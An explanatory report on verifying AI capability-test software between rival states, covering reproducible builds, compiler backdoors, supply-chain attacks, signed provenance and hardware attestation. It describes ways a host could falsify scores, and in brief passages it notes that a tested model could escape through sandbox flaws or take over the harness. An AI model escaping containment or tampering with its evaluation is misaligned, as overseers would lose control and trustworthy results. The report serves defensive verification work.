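SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that many companies and US government agencies used to manage their networks. In December 2020, the public learned that intruders had hidden a backdoor in it. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped investigate, explains how they did it. The intruders installed a small program on the server that built Orion. Once a second, it checked whether a build had started. If so, it swapped one source file for a version that contained the backdoor, waited for the build to finish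 and put the original back.

The program first checked that the original file's hash matched the one it expected, because a failed build would have made the developers look for a cause. The added lines also turned off compiler warnings about themselves. Anyone who read the source code before or after the build would have found nothing wrong.

Krebs on Security (2021) reported that SolarWinds then signed the altered program and sent it to customers as a normal update. The signature was genuine, but it only proved that the file came from SolarWinds. The intruders had practised with harmless-looking test code in an October 2019 update, months before they inserted the backdoor. According to SecurityWeek, they sent further malware to only a few hundred customers, so the other customers had less to notice.

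If somebody had compiled the original source on a clean machine, the result would have differed from the program that SolarWinds shipped. But this difference would have revealed the tampering only if untampered builds of Orion always matched each other, and builds of most software don't match unless the developers have worked to make them reproducible.

### Why honest builds differ

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical files. This definition comes from *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a talk about Debian, a free operating system assembled from tens of thousands of software packages. The talk lists timestamps first among the common causes of mismatches.

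| Cause | How it changes the binary | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current time into the file | Leave the time out, or give every tool the same agreed date |
| Paths | The compiler records which folder held the source | Use the same folder name, or have the compiler replace it |
| File order | Disks list files in different orders, and the tools join them in that order | Sort the list first |
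| Parallelism | Processor cores finish their parts in a different order each time | Sort the parts before joining them, or use one core |
| Locale | Language settings change how tools sort names and write dates | Fix one language setting |
| Machine details | A tool copies in the computer's name or system version | Build in an isolated environment with fixed values |

The remedies are simple, but finding out which one a program needs can take a long time. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, examined failures in Nixpkgs, another large collection of packages, and traced about 15% of them to build dates. *Nix* (2026), a paper on the system behind Nixpkgs, lists three other causes from the same study: environment variables (2.2%), build identifiers (2.2%) and descriptions of the operating system (1.3%). These four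 causes together explain at most about a fifth of the failures. Engineers have to investigate the rest case by case.

### Comparing builds under a treaty

For a shared harness, the two states could proceed as follows:

1. They sign the hash of the agreed source code and a build recipe, which names the exact compiler and libraries and fixes the settings in the table.
2. Each state compiles the source at home, on machines that it chose itself.
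3. Each state hashes its binary, and they compare the hashes.
4. If the hashes match, both states sign that hash, and only a binary with that hash counts as the approved tool.
5. If the hashes differ, engineers find the cause, correct the source or the recipe, and start again.

Neither state has to trust the other, because each can compare the binary it receives with the one it built. In the invented example, suppose the host's build server added a line that recorded ten successes as timeouts. The monitor's build would not contain that line, so the hashes would differ. To avoid detection, an outside attacker like the one at SolarWinds would have to alter both states' builds in exactly the same way.

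In a treaty with many members, smaller states might rely on builds by others. The builders should then commit to their hashes before revealing them, as with the random seed, so that nobody can copy a hash instead of building the software.

The parties would be unwise to accept a mismatch between two binaries just because it looks harmless. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, warns that it can be extremely difficult to show that a difference has no effect when an adversary may have caused it. Removing the difference is usually easier.

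### How much software is reproducible

Debian has two test systems. One rebuilds each package under the conditions that Debian recorded when it first built the package, and compares the result with the copy that Debian distributes. The other varies the conditions to find hidden causes of mismatches. Levsen reports results from the first system. Reproducible Builds, a project that works on this problem across many systems, publishes results from the second. The Debian figures in the table are for the standard type of PC processor.

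| Collection | Date | Method | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian forky (the next release) | May 2026 | Rebuild under recorded conditions | 97.2% |
| Debian trixie (the current release) | May 2026 | Rebuild under recorded conditions | 95.6% |
| Debian forky | June 2026 | Build under varied conditions | 95.4% |
| Debian forky | October 2025 | Build under varied conditions | 96.3% |
| Nixpkgs | 2017–2023 versions, published 2025 | Rebuild in downloaded build environments | 69–91%, rising over time |

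The Nixpkgs study covered more than 709,000 package builds. Its method did not establish whether the downloaded build environments were reproducible, but *Nix* cites another study by the same team that found 99.99% of them were.

The rates can also fall. The number of forky packages that failed to match under varied conditions rose from 761 in October 2025 to 1,256 in June 2026. In May, Debian began blocking new packages from forky if they weren't reproducible, and also blocking updates that made a reproducible package stop matching. Packages that were already failing can stay for now, and Debian (2026) told developers how to request exceptions.

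Security updates for trixie had a lower rate, 82.7%, although only 15 source packages failed. Two states would also have the least time to argue about urgent patches.

Even a 97.2% reproducibility rate is rather low for a harness with many components. If each of Inspect's 41 packages had an independent 97.2% chance of being reproducible, the chance that all of them were would be only about 31%. On average, about one would fail, and the parties could repair it or do without it. Levsen calls full reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical". That is optimistic for an entire operating system, but two governments could reasonably insist on full reproducibility for one small tool.

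### Thompson's compiler attack

If both states use the same corrupt compiler, they will build the same corrupt harness and their hashes will match. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that could corrupt programs without leaving any trace in source code.

The attack works because programmers often write a compiler in its own language, so the old version has to compile the new one. In Thompson's harmless example, a programmer makes a compiler treat the symbol \v as character number 11 by writing the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiling it. The programmer can then replace the number in the source with \v, because the compiled binary already translates \v to 11. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but every later version inherits it from the previous version's binary.

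Thompson passed on a backdoor in the same way. He changed the compiler to add a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. A second change made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. After compiling this version into a binary, he could restore the compiler's clean source. Anyone who compiled that source with the corrupt binary would get another corrupt binary.

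The programmer Russ Cox obtained Thompson's original code and ran it on an emulator of 1970s Unix. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) reports that the attack took 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. Cox rebuilt both the compiler and the login program from clean source, and the secret password still worked. Thompson had tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. By Cox's account, the group became suspicious only because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

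A modern version could recognise a scorer instead of a login program. Inspect's use of Python would not prevent this, because the Python interpreter is itself a compiled program. The two states also could not solve the problem by building the harness with different compilers, because these almost always produce different binaries from the same source, which would leave no matching hashes to compare.

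### Diverse double-compiling

Diverse double-compiling solves this problem by using a second compiler to check the first. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998, and David A. Wheeler developed it in his dissertation, with a formal proof and several demonstrations.

Let A be the binary of the suspect compiler, s its published source code, and T a second compiler from a different maker. Write c(s, X) for the binary that compiler X produces from s. In the simplest case, A is supposed to have compiled itself, and the procedure has four steps:

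1. Compile s with A and check that c(s, A) = A. This shows that the build is reproducible, but Thompson's corrupt compiler would also pass.
2. Compile s with the second compiler to get B₁ = c(s, T).
3. Compile s again, this time with B₁, to get B₂ = c(s, B₁).
4. Compare B₂ with A, bit by bit.

B₁ will not match A, because T translates source code differently. But if A is honest, B₁ and A are two translations of the same program and should behave the same way. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. Here the program is a compiler, so its output is another binary. Given the same input s, B₁ and A should produce identical output, so B₂ should equal A.

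If A contains Thompson's backdoor, the match fails. The backdoor is not in s, and T presumably does not insert it, so neither B₁ nor B₂ should contain it. Wheeler tried this with a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and the comparison exposed the extra code.

When a different compiler, such as an older version, produced A, step 2 uses the source of that parent compiler, s_P. The final test is whether c(s, c(s_P, T)) = A.

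The proof depends on several assumptions. T must support every language feature the source uses, including non-standard ones. The compiler that the source describes must always give the same output for the same input. One small compiler that Wheeler tested did not, because it used memory it had never set. The machines that run the procedure must carry it out as written, and the build must use the same settings as the original.

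T must also be free of hidden features that would affect this result. It can otherwise be slow, buggy or even malicious. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to corrupt T in a way that had exactly the same effect as the corruption in A. The defender can make this very difficult by choosing T late, using several compilers in turn or writing one in secret.

This suits rival states unusually well because they don't have to agree on a compiler that both trust. The United States could choose one T and China another, without either revealing its choice, and both should get the same B₂. They could then use A to build the harness and compare hashes as before.

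A match proves, under these assumptions, that A corresponds to s, but s could still be harmful, so reviewers have to read the compiler's source, and the parent's if that is different. They also have to check every version. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which somebody adds malicious code to one version of the source and removes it from the next, once the binary can reproduce it.

A mismatch proves only that one of the assumptions was false. When Wheeler used an Intel compiler to check GCC, a large and widely used compiler, his first results differed because GCC had recorded the full name of his working folder. They still differed after he corrected that, because GCC's build process, contrary to its documentation, copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it. Once he fixed this, the binaries matched.

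Wheeler built the GCC binary for this test himself. A colleague had tried to check the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but the Fedora project had not recorded enough about how it was built. Intel's compiler also rejected three newer versions of GCC. Two states would therefore do better to choose a compiler that other compilers can compile, and to record every build setting from the start.

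### Bootstrapping from 357 bytes

Another defence, called bootstrapping, is to start from a program small enough to check by hand rather than from a large compiler binary. The parties could use that program to build a slightly more capable one, and continue until they have a modern compiler.

Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes such a chain for Guix, a package manager and operating system. It starts with a 357-byte program called hex0, which turns pairs of typed characters into bytes. A person can read its commented source and compare each pair with the corresponding byte of the binary. According to Guix's manual, the binary can therefore count as source code.

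The chain runs from hex0 through a series of simple tools to Mes, a basic C compiler, then to TinyCC, a somewhat better one, then to an old version of GCC and finally to newer ones. More than 22,000 packages depend on this chain. An attacker using Thompson's method would have no large inherited compiler in which to hide the backdoor.

When Guix announced the chain, it still relied on a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes, more than 70,000 times the size of hex0, to control the first steps. The builds also needed an existing Linux kernel and worked only on Intel-type processors. Newer software makes such a chain harder to build, because GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013 and a basic Linux library has required Python since 2018.

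The Go programming language has a shorter chain. As Cox explains, each version of its compiler can be built from an earlier release, going back to one written in C. The parties would still need to trust a C compiler, but they could check it with diverse double-compiling.

### What the parties could rebuild in an AI stack

These methods work best for open-source programs that run on ordinary processors, which could include the harness and the scorer. They help much less with the software that runs the model.

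Python software usually comes as wheels, ready-made packages that often contain compiled code. Rebuilding them all from source may require several compilers. For example, Inspect's token counter, tiktoken, is partly written in the Rust language, so the parties would have to check a Rust compiler too. PyTorch, a library that many inference engines depend on, is far larger. Its wheels for Nvidia's accelerators are hundreds of megabytes in size and rely on Nvidia libraries with no public source code.

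Nvidia publishes the source of the kernel part of its Linux driver. It keeps the rest of the driver, the chips' firmware and its main mathematical libraries closed. The two states can hash the closed files to confirm that their copies match, but they have no source to compile or to compare the files with. Even open-source code for Nvidia's chips normally passes through a closed Nvidia compiler at the last step. Wheeler's method can't be used to check that compiler, because it requires the compiler's source as well as a second compiler able to compile it, and the states don't have the source.

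Some of the code does not exist until the test begins. Inference engines often use just-in-time compilation to produce kernels, the small programs that run on the accelerator, while the engine is starting or running. The kernels can depend on the chip and the driver version. Some tools also time several variants and keep the fastest, so two runs on the same machine may use different kernels. The parties could prevent this by compiling the kernels in advance, hashing them and blocking the engine from producing new ones. The engine would lose some speed, and the parties would have to repeat the work for each type of chip.

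| Part | Can the parties rebuild it? | What they could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and scorer | Yes, if they keep the number of packages small | Remove packages that they cannot reproduce |
| Operating system and sandbox | Mostly | Choose only reproducible packages |
| Open-source inference engine | In part, with much work | Compile the kernels in advance and hash them |
| Host's private inference engine | Only where the host allows access to the source | Rebuild it in a controlled building |
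| Nvidia's libraries, closed driver parts and firmware | No | Hash the files and check the model's replies by other means |
| Model weights | No, because training again would be too costly and would probably give different numbers | Hash the weights |

The home country of the closed files' maker partly determines which side should worry about them. If the United States is the host, a Chinese monitor would have reason to treat Nvidia's software as equipment supplied by the host. If China is the host and uses Nvidia's chips, it might fear that the same software could leak its model's weights to the monitor.

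Wheeler suggests that governments could require the makers of compilers for critical software to hand over the source and build instructions. The US government might be able to require this of Nvidia, but it would be very unlikely to let Chinese engineers take the source home. Both delegations could instead watch a rebuild in a closed building, as long as each could check the machines and compilers there. Nvidia would have to agree to that or be forced to, and its competitors' governments would learn from the source how it gets the most out of its chips.

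Without such access, the parties can at least keep the harness and scorer on a separate, ordinary computer. A corrupt GPU library could not then change the score directly, but it could still make the model perform worse, for instance by doing some of the arithmetic less precisely. A model that should have solved 88 tasks might solve only 78. The scorer would correctly report 78, and every hash on the separate computer would match.

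## Pinned dependencies, software bills of materials and signed provenance

Two states can build identical harnesses only if they use identical components, and most of those components come from people who have no part in the agreement. Volunteers and companies in many countries write the 41 packages that Inspect needs, and any of them could release a new version just before a test.

Pinning a dependency means specifying exactly what to install instead of accepting the newest release. The easiest way is to name a version, but a version number is a label that whoever controls the publisher's account can sometimes move. In March 2025, attackers did this to tj-actions/changed-files, a small tool that more than 23,000 software projects used in their automated builds. They moved its existing version labels to malicious code, so projects that specified an old version by name received the malicious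 code. Projects that had pinned the hash of the old code were safe. Under a treaty, the host would also control the network in its own data centre and could supply a different file under the correct name and version number.

A lock file lists every package in the finished program, with its exact version and hash. An entry for an invented package might look like this, with the hash shortened from 64 characters:

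```
answer-parser==1.4.2
    --hash=sha256:5e0c...b71f
    # via scoring-tools
```

The last line records that another package, scoring-tools, needs this one. The harness's developers may never have heard of answer-parser, but an error in it could change a test result from pass to fail. When pip, Python's usual installer, finds hashes in such a list, it computes the hash of every file it downloads and stops if one doesn't match. It also stops if any package in the dependency tree has no hash on the list.

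Pinning only Inspect's 41 direct dependencies would leave the packages they depend on free to change. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), a study of npm, JavaScript's main package system, suggests that pinning only direct dependencies is futile against malicious updates and can be counterproductive.

Lock files often list several hashes for one version of a package, because the publisher offers separate files for different processors. Two states could use the same lock file and install different files, so a treaty lock file should allow only one file per package. Both sides should also store copies of all the files, so that nobody has to download anything at the test site.

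### What to pin besides code

A score also depends on data and settings that an ordinary lock file doesn't cover.

| Item | What it does | How a change could alter the result | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container image | Packages a program with the system files it needs | A newer library changes how a tool behaves | The image's hash instead of its name |
| Task set | Supplies the questions, materials and answers | New wording makes a task easier or harder | The hash of every file |
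| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens | The model receives text in a form it was not trained on | The hash of its vocabulary and rules |
| Chat template | Adds markers that separate instructions from replies | Wrong markers confuse a capable model | The hash of the template |
| Scorer model | Judges answers that ordinary code cannot | A different model marks more strictly or generously | The hash of its weights, plus its prompt and settings |
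| Sampling settings | Control how random and how long the replies are | A short limit cuts off answers | Every value, including the defaults |

The practice servers in the invented example need particular care because developers often distribute such a server as a recipe that downloads current packages at each build. If the maker of one package has since fixed the weakness that the task relies on, the model can't break into the rebuilt server and fails a task it could have solved a year earlier. Pinning the finished image prevents this by preserving the weakness.

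The parties cannot pin a scorer model that they reach over the internet, because the company running the model can change its weights without changing its name. They would need a scorer whose weights they both hold.

They could then list all the hashes in one file, called a manifest, and sign its hash, which would cover every item. The monitor could include a hash of its secret tasks so the host could check afterwards that nobody had swapped them.

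### What a software bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Unlike a lock file, which an installer can enforce, an SBOM only describes a product. Its main use is to quickly identify which products contain a component that has turned out to be faulty.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and 17 partner agencies updated the basic requirements in July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) specifies 17 data fields, ten of them new since the 2021 edition, including each component's hash and the signature of whoever compiled the list. The 2021 edition required only top-level dependencies, but the list should now also cover the dependencies of those dependencies. Whoever compiles the list also has to state whether a missing item is unknown or deliberately withheld.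 A host could therefore mark parts of its inference engine as withheld, and the monitor could see where the gaps were.

An SBOM doesn't show that a component is safe, and it may leave out files that aren't code, such as the tasks. It may also leave out malicious components, since whoever planted one would be unlikely to list it. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that the guidance has no way to check for such omissions. CISA treats completeness checks as outside the document's scope, though it suggests using analysis tools to look for unlisted components.

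In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of contents for an AI system's software bill of materials (SBOM). It includes the tokenizer type and hashes of models and datasets, including evaluation datasets. It doesn't mention chat templates or sampling settings, so two installations could have identical SBOMs and still produce different scores.

Governments have mostly recommended SBOMs rather than required them. Agencies from 15 countries endorsed CISA's *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025), but none were from China or Russia, and neither country co-wrote the 2026 guidance. TechInformed reports that a January 2026 US budget office memorandum allows, but does not oblige, federal agencies to demand SBOMs from suppliers.

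The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and will require makers of digital products to draw up an SBOM covering "at the very least the top-level dependencies", according to the text in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*. Makers must show it to the authorities on a reasoned request but don't have to publish it. The full product rules apply from December 2027, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains.

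A list of top-level dependencies would not be enough for a treaty harness, because it would omit indirect ones such as answer-parser. Two rival states could still use the existing file formats. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two formats in common use, are open standards, and the International Organization for Standardization, to which both the United States and China belong, has adopted SPDX.

### How signed provenance works

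Provenance is a signed record of which source, builder and inputs produced a file. in-toto, an open framework that began at New York University, creates such a record for each step of production. For a treaty harness, it could work like this:

1. Both governments sign a layout, which is a plan that names the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files should pass between them.
2. The reviewers approve the source code and sign a record of its hash.
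3. A build server compiles the source and signs a record of the hashes of what went in and what came out.
4. Another server packs the program into a container image and signs a similar record.
5. Before installation, a checking program confirms that the right party signed each record and that the hashes leaving each step match those entering the next.

An intruder who replaced the program between steps 3 and 4 would break the chain of hashes, but one inside the build server, as at SolarWinds, would leave the chain intact because the server would sign the corrupted program's hash as usual. To guard against this, the layout can require two builders to sign the same output hash. Each state could supply one builder, provided that the build is reproducible.

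SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard that grew out of Google's internal practice, grades how hard a build record is to forge. At Level 1, the record may be unsigned and easy to fake. At Level 2, a dedicated build service produces and signs the record, instead of a developer's own computer. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the code being built. Every level depends on the service's operator being honest. A monitor could not assume this of a service in the host's country, so a Level 3 record from there would mainly protect both states against outsiders.

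Sigstore, a free public signing service, removes the need for long-lived keys, which can be stolen. A developer logs in through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links a new key to that account. The developer signs the file and discards the private key. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

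The log's software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. Changing an old entry would change that final hash, so outsiders who saved a copy of it can detect the change. Proving that a log of a billion entries contains a particular entry takes only about 30 hashes. A thief who takes over a developer's account can still sign a malicious file, but the signature becomes public, so the developer can notice it.

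### Who holds the keys

These systems suit companies and open-source projects that are willing to rely on the same service. A Chinese delegation would have little reason to rely on Sigstore, whose operators are largely American and which accepts logins from Google, Microsoft and GitHub. The two states could instead each run their own log and record every entry in both. If either government altered an entry in its log, the two logs would no longer match.

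They could approve the release itself by threshold signing, in which a file counts as approved only after a set number of key holders sign it, in this case both states. Each state would keep its private key in its own capital, and the installer at the test site would hold the two public keys and reject any manifest without both signatures. The tool would contain no secret, so this arrangement would comply with MacArthur and colleagues' rule against hidden keys. Each state could also use its own national algorithms, such as China's SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashes, so that a weakness in one country's algorithms would not be enough to forge an approval.

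Some cryptographic schemes let two parties hold shares of one private key and produce a single signature without ever combining the shares. Two ordinary signatures serve the same purpose here and are easier for both delegations to understand.

Signatures also remain valid after the governments change their minds. If version 3.2 corrects a flaw in version 3.1, a host could still install 3.1, because both governments' signatures on it remain valid. Each approval should therefore have an end date, and the governments should regularly sign a short list of the versions still in force.

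Either state could block a release by refusing to sign, even if the release contained an urgent fix. The states could give a third key to an international inspectorate and accept any two of the three signatures. But then the inspectorate and one state could change the tool over the other state's objection. A state with model weights to protect would probably reject that arrangement.

### The xz and LiteLLM attacks

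xz is a compression program that nearly every version of Linux includes. Over more than two years, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, this person released two versions with a backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux servers. Part of the malicious code was in the public source, disguised as test data. The script that activated it was only in the packages that Jia Tan released. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor because logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable ones.

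LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through a single interface, and other AI tools often install it automatically. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions containing code that stole passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers' provisional account, traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner they used while preparing releases. The public source code did not contain the malicious code, and the attackers seem to have uploaded their packages directly to PyPI, Python's public package index.

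The maintainers estimate that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but they advise anyone who installed LiteLLM during a period of more than five hours to check whether they were affected. FutureSearch (2026), the firm that first reported the problem to PyPI, found that one version ran its code through a file that Python loads automatically. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because its dependencies were pinned, but people whose other software installed LiteLLM without a fixed version were exposed.

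| Measure | xz | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hashes | No help to anyone who had pinned a bad version | Would have blocked the new packages |
| SBOM | Would have shown which systems needed repair | The same |
| Publisher's signature | Genuine, because the attacker was a maintainer | Useful only if the thieves lacked the signing key |
| Provenance tied to public source | Would have exposed the extra script | Would have exposed packages that matched no public source |
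| Approval by both states | Would have worked only if reviewers questioned the script or test data | Would have blocked the packages, since the thieves had neither state's key |

LiteLLM is the easier case for a provenance check, because the thieves had stolen the ability to publish but had not changed the source. Jia Tan had legitimate authority over both the source and its releases, and could have put the script in the public source as well, where it would have passed a provenance check. A state could place someone like this in a project years before a treaty existed. The parties would have to review each package's history as well as its current code, and should prefer packages with several active maintainers. They would also have to pin their own scanners and build tools, since the LiteLLM attack apparently began with such a tool.

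### Pinning against patching

A pinned tool keeps its known flaws until someone patches it, and the patched version is no longer the one that the two governments certified. *Pinning Is Futile* notes that developers often leave pinned dependencies out of date even when they contain known vulnerabilities, and a certificate would give them another reason to wait. If each of Inspect's 41 packages needed one security repair a year, the parties would face a repair about every nine days. With ten packages, it would be about every five weeks.

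The Cyber Resilience Act contains the same conflict. Products must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and makers must repair later ones without delay. But under the act's recitals on EUR-Lex, a "substantial modification" may require a new assessment. Makers are to issue security updates separately from new features where they can, which keeps the changes small. Two states could require the same separation, so that nobody could slip a new scoring rule into an urgent repair.

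A flaw in the harness's web server is probably harmless for months if the harness runs on a machine without a network connection. A flaw in the sandbox is more urgent because the tested model is inside it and may have read a public description of the flaw during training. The 2026 incidents showed that models will sometimes use whatever route they find.

One government may also learn of a flaw before the other. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in products covered by the act through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. China has required makers since 2021 to report vulnerabilities to its industry ministry within two days. A government might keep such a report to itself, as it might with a flaw found in a joint code review, so the agreement should require both governments to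 share any report about a component in the manifest.

Full recertification can be slow, as makers of American voting machines have found, so the parties could agree in advance on a shorter procedure for urgent repairs. Each would read the changed lines, rebuild the harness in its own country and rescore the same 400 stored transcripts with the old and new versions. If their new hashes matched and no score changed, they could sign a temporary approval for, say, 60 days while the full review continued. Rescoring would not reveal a change in the sandbox or the time limits, so the parties would also need a trial run on a model that both possess.

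The parties would still have to decide what to do if somebody discovers a flaw the day before a test. Postponing the test for any flaw would let a host delay an unwelcome test by announcing one, but never postponing might let the model escape through a known hole. A reasonable rule would be to postpone only for flaws that threaten containment or could expose the host's secrets. If the flaw is in the scorer, the test could go ahead on time, and the parties could rescore the transcripts once they had both signed the repair.

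## Showing that the approved tool is the one running

Both governments' signatures on a manifest identify the version they approved, but the host's staff could still install that version in front of the inspectors and load another one after they leave. Asking the computer for the hash of its own program doesn't prevent this, because an altered program can return the approved hash. Hash checks on voting machines have the same weakness. The monitor needs to get the hash from a part of the machine that the program can't change.

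### Measured boot and remote attestation

A computer starts in stages. A small program fixed in the chip loads the firmware, the firmware loads the operating system, and the operating system loads the harness. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds the hash to a register, a small protected store whose contents no program can erase or overwrite while the machine is running. The rule for adding a hash is:

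new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

The final value depends on every program in the chain and on their order. An altered harness can't avoid detection, because the previous stage recorded the harness's hash before the harness began to run.

Attestation is a statement signed by hardware about which software it has loaded. The hardware is usually a processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates a program from the machine's owner and encrypts its memory. Remote attestation between a monitor and a host's machine could go as follows:

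1. The monitor chooses a random number, the challenge, and sends it to the machine.
2. The program inside the TEE generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one.
3. The processor signs the register's value, the challenge and the new public key, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The monitor checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the register's value with the one it expects.
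5. If both are right, the monitor encrypts its tasks with the new public key, and only the program in that TEE can read them.

Without the challenge, the host could save a genuine attestation, load an altered harness and then send the saved attestation. An attestation containing the monitor's random number must have been signed after the monitor chose that number, so it must be recent. The new public key prevents the host from forwarding the challenge to an unaltered machine and running the test on an altered one. The altered machine would not have the private key, so it could not read the tasks.

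The monitor also needs to know what value to expect. If the build is reproducible, each state can calculate the value at home from the approved files. For firmware from a maker the monitor doesn't trust, Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties produce the value together by simulating an approved start-up on a machine that protects both sides' secrets.

An attestation covers only what the machine loaded, so if the tested model took over the harness an hour later, the register would not change. Repeated challenges at random times could reveal that the host had restarted the machine with other software, but they would not detect such a takeover.

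### How Attestable Audits works

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to AI testing. In its design, the model provider corresponds to the host and the auditor corresponds to the monitor. Neither has to show its files to the other.

A TEE starts from a public image, which is a file containing its operating system and basic programs. It then publishes an attestation with a new public key. The provider checks the attestation, encrypts the model's weights with the key and sends them in. The auditor does the same with the test code and the tasks. The TEE decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the test in a sandbox so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the system. The test code may output only one overall score.

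The processor then signs a final attestation that links the score to the hash of the weights, the hash of the test code and tasks, and the register's value. The score and the attestation go into a transparency log, and the TEE shuts down without storing anything. Outsiders can download the image and its build scripts, rebuild the image and check that its value matches the one in the attestation, but they never see the weights or the tasks.

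The design also covers use of the model after the test. A second TEE loads the model only if its hash matches that of the audited model, and then signs each reply it gives to a user. A monitor could use these signatures to check that the host had deployed the model it submitted for testing, but only for copies that ran inside TEEs.

A treaty version would need several additions. The published protocols don't protect against replay, so a host might submit an old score for a model it had agreed to test again. Including a new challenge in the final attestation would prevent this. The paper's text describes the attestation as covering the score, but its pseudocode lists only the hashes of the model and the test as data to sign. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would let someone publish a different score with a valid attestation.

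Baker and colleagues also propose that chips keep a protected count of the certificates they issue, which would reveal any runs the host discarded.

The secret test code is a harder problem for the host, which would have to let a program it had never read work directly on its weights. Schnabl and colleagues rely on the sandbox and the single score to prevent leaks. Two states that had already reviewed a harness together could put it in the public image and keep only the tasks secret.

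### What the prototype achieved

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE for cloud customers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with eight billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, summaries of news articles and toxic replies. The table compares the enclave with an ordinary processor using the same number of cores and with a graphics processor (GPU), the usual AI accelerator.

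| Measure | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the model | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but by its own prices, that is the ratio between an ordinary processor and the GPU. The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, or roughly 48 times as much as the GPU. Nearly all of the slowdown came from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that using GPUs with TEE features could reduce the overhead to about five times.

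If each of the 400 intrusion tasks in the invented example took 100,000 tokens, the enclave would need about 250 days to finish them and the GPU just over two days. These estimates are for a compressed model of about four gigabytes, while the invented model is a thousand gigabytes. The three benchmarks also needed only one reply to each prompt. An intrusion test would need practice servers too, and the parties would have to put them inside a TEE or find another way to show that nobody had altered them.

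The design also includes an optional first step in which a TEE compresses the provider's model and attests that the smaller version came from the full one. That attestation doesn't show that the smaller version is equally capable. Part of the gap in the multiple-choice scores came from replies that the test code could not parse, and the compressed model scored 57.4% when those were excluded. But even a drop of two percentage points would bring the invented model from 22% down to the permitted 20%, so a monitor should insist on testing the model at the precision the host uses.

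### Confidential computing on AI accelerators

Chip makers sell TEE features under the name "confidential computing". Nvidia's H100 accelerator shipped with them in 2023, and Google announced in May 2025 that it would offer H100s with these features in its cloud, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Baker and colleagues write that Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or announced versions for their own AI chips.

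In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that the technology did not support several GPUs working together. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the hypothetical one-terabyte model would need at least 13. Nvidia says that its newer products extend the protection to groups of accelerators and the links between them, and that the Rubin system it announced in January 2026 covers a rack of 72. A rack that size would be large enough for a frontier model, but reviewers would have much more hardware and firmware to examine.

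The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues describe the pilot as a programme for running confidential safety evaluations. The results are encouraging for voluntary testing, but the participants cooperated, and the designers of a treaty would have to assume that the host might attack its own machines.

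### When the host owns the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the equipment costs under $1,000, compared with earlier estimates of around $170,000 for such equipment. With the stolen keys, an attacker can also defeat Nvidia's protection by running an AI model outside any TEE and still passing attestation.

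The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and a host has both. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes. With such a key, the host in the invented example could produce a valid attestation that the approved harness had recorded 78 successes, whatever the model had actually done. The host could also read the monitor's tasks before the test. The weights are less of a concern, since the host already has them.

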